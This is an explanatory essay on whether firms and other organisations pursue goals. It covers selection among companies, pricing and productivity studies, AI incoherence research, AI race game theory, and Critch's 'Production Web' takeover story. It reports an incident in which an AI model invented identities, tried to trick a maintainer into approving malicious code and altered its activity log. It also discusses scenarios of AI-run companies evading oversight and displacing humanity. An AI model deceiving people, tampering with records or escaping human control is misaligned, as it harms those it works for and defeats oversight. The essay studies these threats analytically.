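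The US Supreme Court addressed this question in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The Christian family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected to paying for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. Some lower-court judges had suggested that a for-profit company could not claim religious freedom because its only purpose was to make money. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, replied that corporate law does not require such companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else", and that many don't. The case was decided under a federal law about religion, so his remark doesn't settle what directors owe shareholders in Delaware, but it describes the usual position fairly well. Directors who spend money on staff or neighbours and call it good for business will almost always win in court, though a director who says publicly that shareholders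 don't matter may lose.

### Survivors that never calculated

Even if the law leaves directors this much freedom, competition might force them to maximise profit. The economist Armen Alchian thought that competition could produce much of the same behaviour without anyone maximising profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he pointed out that "maximise profit" is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. Suppose one product will almost certainly earn £1 million, while another has an even chance of earning £4 million or losing £1 million. Nobody can know which will earn more until after the choice is made.

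Alchian suggested looking at firms' results instead of their motives. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look wise although they were just lucky. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, different travellers will advance, although none of them has changed direction.

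The same reasoning can predict how an industry will respond to higher wages. Every employer might truthfully tell a researcher that wages don't affect how many people they hire. But when wages rise, companies that already use fewer workers per machine have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average number of workers per machine falls. An economist who assumed that employers had calculated the best response would correctly predict the direction of the change but be wrong about its cause.

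Alchian thought real business people were less blind than the travellers. He said they copy whatever successful companies seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up, and sometimes copy it badly and find something better by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both mainstream defenders of that assumption and evolutionary economists, who study selection among firms, now claim Alchian's paper as support for their views. The evolutionary economists seem to have the better claim, because Alchian insisted that firms need only *some* profit to survive, and can make it by doing better than their actual competitors, even if none of them is trying hard.

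A firm's long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. According to Alchian, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs took over. (The standard formula gives about 80 and 8, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) So before we credit a century-old company with good judgement, we need to know how many other companies started when it did.

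### Coaches who kick too often

*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005) examines whether American football teams should kick on fourth down, as they usually do. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If the fourth fails, the other team takes over where the ball is, so teams usually kick instead, either to try for three points or to send the ball far down the field. Football suits the paper's question because the choice affects a team's profits mainly through its chances of winning, and coaches can easily see what other teams do. Head coaches earned roughly $3 million a year, and more than a fifth left or were replaced each year.

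Romer used records of 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball is worth at each position on the field. Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line early in the game. A kick almost certainly brings three points. Going for a touchdown brings seven points about three times in seven, so it also averages three. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start two yards from their own goal line, much farther back than after a score. Going for the touchdown therefore raises the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in the sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

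In the first quarters of these games, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it would have been better on average. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking would have been better. Romer estimated that bolder choices throughout the game would have won a team about one extra game every three seasons.

Because teams rarely went for it on fourth down, Romer estimated their chances from third downs. The results of 1,338 real fourth-down attempts matched his estimates almost exactly. Coaches may have gone for it when they expected to succeed, so this check isn't perfect, but only a large error could explain away nine kicks out of nine.

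Romer's results count against the idea that managers who are well paid and easily fired will make the best choices for their organisations. A coach may get more blame for a failed gamble than for a routine kick followed by a defeat. The results are weaker evidence about bankruptcy, because a bad football team doesn't disappear. The league even gives the worst team first pick of the new players. Teams have since become much bolder on fourth down, helped by analysts who make calculations like Romer's. People noticed the mistake and corrected it without cautious teams having to die out.

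### One price for every shop

Supermarkets can go bankrupt, yet they forgo profits they could earn. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) used checkout data on 1,365 products from 9,415 American food stores. In the average chain, customers' income per head was about $23,100 at one of the poorer stores and $41,600 at one of the richer ones, but the chains charged nearly the same prices across their stores.

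DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how strongly each store's customers react to price, to work out which prices would earn the most. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by *e* per cent, the most profitable price is the cost multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1). At one of a typical chain's more price-sensitive stores, *e* is 2.81, so an item that costs the chain $1 should sell for about $1.55. At one of its less sensitive stores, *e* is 2.22, so the same item should sell for about $1.82, which is 17% more. The actual price difference between such stores averaged 0.4%. The model implies that the median chain earned about $16.1 million a year less than it would have at the most profitable prices, a loss equal to 1.6% of its revenue.

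Stores that changed hands give the clearest evidence that the chain determines the price. When 114 stores moved from one chain to another, they promptly switched to the new owner's prices, although they still served the same kinds of customers.

Price differences between chains fit the model much better, since chains with richer customers charge more. Someone who assumes a supermarket chain maximises profit will therefore predict its general price level fairly well but be badly wrong about how prices vary between its stores.

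Some managers told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that customers would resent paying different prices at different stores. That may be a good reason for caution that the model leaves out. But few shoppers compare prices in Ohio with prices in Wisconsin, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more. A former retail executive explained that any new pricing method has to fit in with budgets for discounts and regional profit targets, and imagined a manager objecting, "Your science does not solve my job." A company relies on budgets and targets to hold a goal at all, but here they seem to have got in the way of pursuing it.

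### How strong is selection?

If selection were strong, badly run companies should be rare. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen looked for them in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007). Their team telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked about 18 practices, such as tracking performance and dealing with underperforming workers, and scored each from 1 to 5 without telling the managers. Companies with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive. But many companies scored very low, especially where competition was weak or where a family had handed the company down to the eldest son.

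Interviews can't show whether good management causes success or whether successful companies can simply afford it. Bloom and other colleagues later gave free management advice to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants, whose productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't heard of the recommended practices or hadn't believed they would pay.

Chad Syverson reports in his review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that, within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Some of that gap may come from measurement errors or differences in quality, but a process that quickly removed inefficient plants would be unlikely to leave so wide a gap.

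Syverson's earlier study of ready-mixed concrete helps explain when selection works. Wet concrete soon sets, so builders have to buy it nearby. An inefficient plant could stay in business if local builders had little choice. Where many plants were close together, builders could easily switch, and Syverson found fewer inefficient plants and higher average productivity.

Companies often disappear. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales, and about half were dead within ten years. But 45% of the deaths were mergers or takeovers, and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations.

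Bankruptcy alone would improve such a population very slowly, by a rough calculation. Half-lives of ten years mean that about 7% of companies disappear each year, so only about one in 180 goes bankrupt or into liquidation. Suppose half of all companies have a bad habit that raises their yearly chance of failing from 0.5% to 1%, another 6.5% of each group disappear each year for other reasons, and new companies copy the survivors. The companies without the habit would then take about 400 years to grow from half of the population to nine-tenths.

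Other kinds of selection may work faster. Good companies can take customers from bad ones without bankrupting them, and an acquirer can replace a bad company's managers. Small private firms also fail much more often than companies that have reached the stock market. But Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's chance of dying hardly depended on its age. If some companies were permanently better at surviving, the weak ones would tend to die first, and the death rate among the survivors should fall. So either the advantages don't last, or some effect of ageing cancels them out.

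Luck could also explain many companies' long lives, as Alchian warned. Daepp and colleagues calculated that with a death rate of 10% a year, regardless of age, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach age 100. None would be expected to reach 200, but several companies in Japan and Europe have, so the same death rate can't apply everywhere.

### Clever organisations and coherent ones

An organisation could fall short of its goal because it pursues several goals at once, or because its departments undo each other's work. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls such an agent a "hot mess" and suspects that more intelligent agents are messier. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning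 how well a single fixed set of goals explains what each one does. The organisations ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and the same was true of the living creatures and the AI models.

This was a small survey of like-minded people's opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The volunteers broadly agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence, so they may not have been answering the same question. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for incoherence, since a sea anemone's aims are easier to guess than a crow's, and a corner shop's easier than a government's. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey neat but too weak to support Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions about AI.

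Sohl-Dickstein and others have since measured AI models' behaviour directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

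Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of size was mixed. In one family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias, which suggests that a committee could be more consistent than its members without being less wrong on average.

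Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure can't support this. A model that is almost never wrong would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent.

The measure also can't distinguish a habit from a goal. The football coaches' mistakes were nearly all in the same direction, so they were mostly bias, but the coaches may have been following a habit rather than pursuing some other goal. Varied behaviour doesn't rule out a goal either, since Romeo might climb the wall one night and bribe the gatekeeper the next. For a more recent example, Fourie cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5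 invented several identities, tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code, and altered the record of its earlier activity when challenged. One incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but this one involved many steps towards a single end, which doesn't look random.

Incoherence doesn't make an organisation harmless either. A commenter on the critical post thought that Google was less coherent but much more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. Ten people who devote 90% of their effort to a common aim put nine people's work into it, while a company of 100,000 that wastes 90% of its effort on rivalries and duplicated projects still puts in the work of 10,000.

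## The race between AI developers: is anyone choosing it?

Many people who build AI say they would rather build it more slowly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". That September Tegmark told the *Guardian* that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause, but competition meant no company could pause alone.

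Company leaders have given much the same account. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, because if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. The same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in.

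If they mean it, the race is a multipolar trap, in which each developer gives up caution that they all value. But such traps vary in strength, and people can weaken some of them.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

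A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. This raises its expected payoff by about 0.01, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by only 0.005, because the team would have won only half the time anyway. Both teams therefore keep reducing safety until *s* is 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25.

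The general formula for this case is *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which means complete safety. The chance of disaster is an as-if goal here, since the teams' choices raise it although no team wants a disaster. It is also easy to remove, because the same two teams would take no risks if their enmity were 0.5.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

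| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that seldom wins has less to lose by being reckless. But they can make it safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

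More surprisingly, knowledge adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak knows it can hardly win without taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to seeing its rival succeed. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon safety altogether to overtake it.

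Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, though funders could favour kinds of research in which teams gain little by being reckless. People have more control over the other quantities. Teams can merge, and joint projects or shared discoveries can reduce enmity. Secrecy is a less straightforward remedy, because teams that hide their progress from one another will struggle to build trust or make agreements.

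### Two ways to slow down together

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be less harsh than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines two countries that could build superintelligent AI. One country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds the AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

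This country has good reason to rush if its rival is going to rush, but rushing while the rival holds back would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Suppose the country values a future led by its rival half as much as one led by itself, and a shared future midway between the two. If the rival holds back, holding back is then worth about 0.68 and rushing 0.50. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.35 (assuming each has an equal chance of finishing first) and holding back 0.20.

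Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each country does what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or rushing. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits this game, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going even if the others paused. With Carlsmith's risks, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if enmity is above about 0.89, meaning each country considers its rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

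This assumes that both countries believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in it may rush no matter what others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

### People in a race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people play such a game. They paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

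The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

About 340 people finished the experiment. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would be related to how they played, but the data supported neither prediction.

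The prize may explain why even a 90% maximum risk of a setback deterred so few people. Two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals, with the odds of choosing Unsafe about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested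 that the leaders were more likely to choose it again.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more carefully people would have played without one. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, while an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates were 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

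If the rules of the race determined how players acted, these figures would be much closer together. The models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people hardly distinguished between the two. People varied more from one another than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

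Some prompts described how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such agents to plan its strategy would therefore have considerable control over how recklessly they raced.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. These results don't refute Armstrong and colleagues, because the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

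Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one model, the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory. In the two-player races, the cautious models never played against a reckless opponent, so they might not stay cautious against one.

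### 320 war games

Communication is one way to reach cooperation in a stag hunt, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested its effect in a game about war. In each of up to ten rounds, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

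Chupilkin used four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) and played 80 games under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

When agents could exchange non-binding messages, the share of games ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Most of this drop came before any agent had read a message, since agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on. First-round wars fell from 51 without messages to 33 with them, and only one war in the games with messages started later. The prospect of talking seems to have made the agents more willing to begin peacefully, much as expecting restraint can in Carlsmith's game.

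Nearly all of the fall came from two models. Messages cut the share of games ending in war by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet had no wars to prevent, because it never attacked in two-agent games of unknown length. Once it knew there would be exactly ten rounds, all of its games ended in war. Some agents explained that nobody has a reason to keep the peace in the last round, so there is no point in keeping it in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

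Chupilkin warns against treating language models as stand-ins for governments. His game also isn't an AI race, since no player gains an advantage by neglecting safety. But it does show that the same models can fight much more or much less when someone changes the conditions around them.

### Could governments hold AI back?

People who doubt that anyone can restrain the race usually point to other countries. A government can regulate the companies in its territory, but Carlsmith notes that no world government exists to regulate governments, and that creating one could concentrate power dangerously. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, reports Scott Alexander's related worry that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, which might leave the reckless ones ahead.

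Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence. It proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Grace thinks people underestimate how often societies turn down useful technology. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although no treaty bans it in every country. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while these infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species until they had agreed on safety rules. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

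Few of these examples involve rivals who feared losing to one another, so nuclear weapons make a better test. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because most governments signed a treaty promising not to build them and accepted inspections. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons was less successful, as the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

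Agreements to restrain rivals are possible, but they need ways of catching cheats. AI makes this hard because the same chips can train a harmless medical system or a dangerous one. But Carlsmith points out that leading AI systems need huge numbers of these chips, which come from a specific supply chain, so governments could start by monitoring that supply chain.

### Talking a race into existence

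Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as the dangers of an actual race. The description can do harm by itself because it leads each side to expect the other to rush, and in a stag hunt that expectation is enough to make both rush. The race framing can also increase hostility by making a rival's victory sound unbearable.

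American politicians have done both. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, which would put enmity close to 1. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, chose speed but presented it as a necessity when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

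Some talk of a race has rested on little evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing it. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build it.

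The American government opens its 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is only one person's account, and the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view. Still, it shows how describing AI development as a race could help to create one. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection gave the same warning in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

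Dropping the language of races wouldn't end the competition, because AI companies would still want one another's customers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that race talk partly reflects real changes in what companies and governments do. But the people who gain most from winning are also well placed to describe the race to everyone else. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most of us, though it matters a great deal to their investors and researchers. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint, confident of running more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too, but everyone falls in if the ice breaks.

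Company leaders sometimes treat the race as something people can control. Amodei's essay calls for limits on selling chips to China, partly so that democracies can be more careful. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules. Amodei and OpenAI were both asking the government to change the conditions of the race, which suggests they believed it could.

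## The Production Web: describing the process without a person in it

A company that drops out of the race to build AI may hardly slow the race, because rivals can hire its researchers and take over its customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch called this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. He counts the race to the bottom on safety as an example and lists Alexander's essay on Moloch as a forerunner, but he wanted to describe the mechanism without naming it after anybody.

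### Walking to a restaurant

Critch's first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who does what. The people in front choose the way and those behind follow, but they can change places several times and the group will still arrive.

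Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. A guest who goes home alone has to disappoint the others, whereas someone who suggests pizza to the group may find that nobody cared much about the restaurant. He suspects that AI is similar, and that shutting down or correcting one company's system might not stop a dangerous process and might even be harder than changing the conditions for every company at once.

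In Critch's dinner example, everyone in the group wants dinner, so the members themselves hold the goal, unlike in the cases that worry him. The supermarket queues level out just as robustly, whoever joins them, though no shopper wants them level. Critch's definition covers both, so a process can be robust and agent-agnostic whether or not anyone is aiming at the result.

### One story with different casts

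Critch's main example is a story about the end of humanity. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and software firms use it to build management assistants. Managers find that the assistants can run their staff and even settle quarrels. Companies that rely on human managers fall behind. Before long, mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities are trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these companies, which Critch calls the Production Web, need no outside suppliers. One of them develops an assistant that can do engineering, including improving the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

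At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors no paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can prove harm in court, because courts judge competition cases mainly by the effect on consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

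Critch then tells the story again with different agents taking the steps.

| Version | What AI takes over first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track |
| 1b | Engineering | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate themselves. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind |
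| 1d | Deal-making, by organisations that consist of software | Governments respond slowly because the benefits look so large |

The first three versions take years, but in 1d, self-copying factories are spreading across the Earth early in the second year. In all four, people lose control and then die out, and competitive pressure to produce operates throughout.

Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement isn't evidence that a real economy would end the same way. One admirer of the post, who has everyone they mentor study it, complains that much of the economy in these stories always makes the most efficient change. Customers may rebel, and large companies can stay inefficient for a long time. For example, some supermarket chains have long charged rich and poor neighbourhoods the same prices, even though this is unprofitable.

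Critch makes a similar comparison using a war. Two hostile countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons. In one version, the system automatically answers an attack with annihilation. In the other, human officers have public orders to do the same when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. More reliable detectors would help, and so would a relationship that didn't depend on each side threatening to destroy the other.

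However, who carries out a step can matter a great deal. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The process of answering threats with threats was robust enough to last for decades, but whether it led to nuclear war may have depended on which officer was working that night.

### Looking outside the cast

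When a process keeps going despite interference, Critch expects to find a control loop, some kind of feedback that corrects departures. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. A company with human managers or engineers loses business until it automates their jobs or closes. Critch writes that the pressure doesn't "care" (his quotation marks) which jobs go first. Like Land's thermostat, competition pulls a single company back towards the pace of its rivals. But nothing fixes that pace, so the industry as a whole is more like the microphone and the loudspeaker, where the feedback builds on itself.

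Stories about AI usually have characters, such as a company, a government and a machine, and readers look for the cause among them. Critch wants readers to look for loops that don't belong to any one character. Someone who has found such a loop can predict that automation will spread without knowing who will automate first, and can try to weaken the loop directly. Other loops are worth strengthening. Critch admires organisations that stay safe through shared routines, and researchers have found such routines on aircraft carriers, where they persist even though the crew constantly changes.

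He declines to call these processes agents because he thinks it "would introduce more confusion than it's worth". For readers who still want to call them agents, he offers an informal definition with two conditions. First, the boundary between the larger agent and the outside world cuts across the boundaries of the smaller agents it runs on. A firm, for example, includes an accountant's decisions at work but not her choice of holiday. Second, the larger agent tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of the smaller ones, as the firm does when the accountant is ill.

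This definition starts with something we already call an agent and specifies when that agent runs on other agents. We can't use it to decide whether a market or the Production Web is an agent, and Critch advises against using it to interpret his post.

The two ways of describing the disaster suggest different remedies. If many agents each contributed to it, we could try to give every one a strong preference against pushing people aside. If competitive pressure squeezed people out, we could try to reduce the pressure and help companies cooperate. Critch compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both apply to the human body, and thinks we arguably need both remedies. He admits that somebody still has to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

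### Christiano's question

In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the story's AI systems fail to do what their owners want, which is a familiar problem. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, argued the same point at length. He said that shareholders want the proceeds of production but also want to stay alive, and asked why an AI aligned with them would maximise production. He also asked why an AI chief executive wouldn't discuss with the board where things were heading.

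The story gives Kosoy and Christiano some support. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which developers tuned early on for productive business. Companies like these resemble a crowd of paperclip maximisers, and each would be dangerous even without competition.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his example, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The directors notice that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the AI to act without them. It warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. The boards are in much the same position as the fish farmers, except that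 they are giving up control over their own companies.

Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owner happy day to day, while drifting further from what the owner really wants, is a standard example of misalignment. That part of the dispute is largely about what "aligned" means. Critch called the AI fairly well aligned because it followed instructions, and Christiano called it misaligned because those instructions led to an outcome the board would hate.

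They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought that keeping everyone safe and comfortable would take a tiny share of a very rich economy's output, so owners who paid for it would lose ground slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and Christiano saves 95%. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, his share would fall by only about a third, which helps his case.)

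But Critch's boards give up their meetings to gain speed, and speed might matter much more. If keeping the meetings halved a company's growth rate, it would grow 100-fold while its rivals grew 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs would fall by 99%. Neither Critch nor Christiano had a measurement of how much a company would lose by keeping the meetings, so we can't tell whether it would earn slightly less or become tiny relative to its rivals.

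Carl Shulman, who had helped to build the model of racing AI teams, thought that governments would step in. A few of them control most of the world's military power and the leading AI and chip companies, and they already regulate businesses for reasons far less serious than extinction. If AI advisers honestly warned their leaders that everyone was going to die, this small group of powerful governments could agree on a deal and enforce it. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more.

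Critch also suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could, because simple aims are easier to share. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose business, so selection ought to work against this. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But any two companies might do that if both gained, whatever their owners valued.

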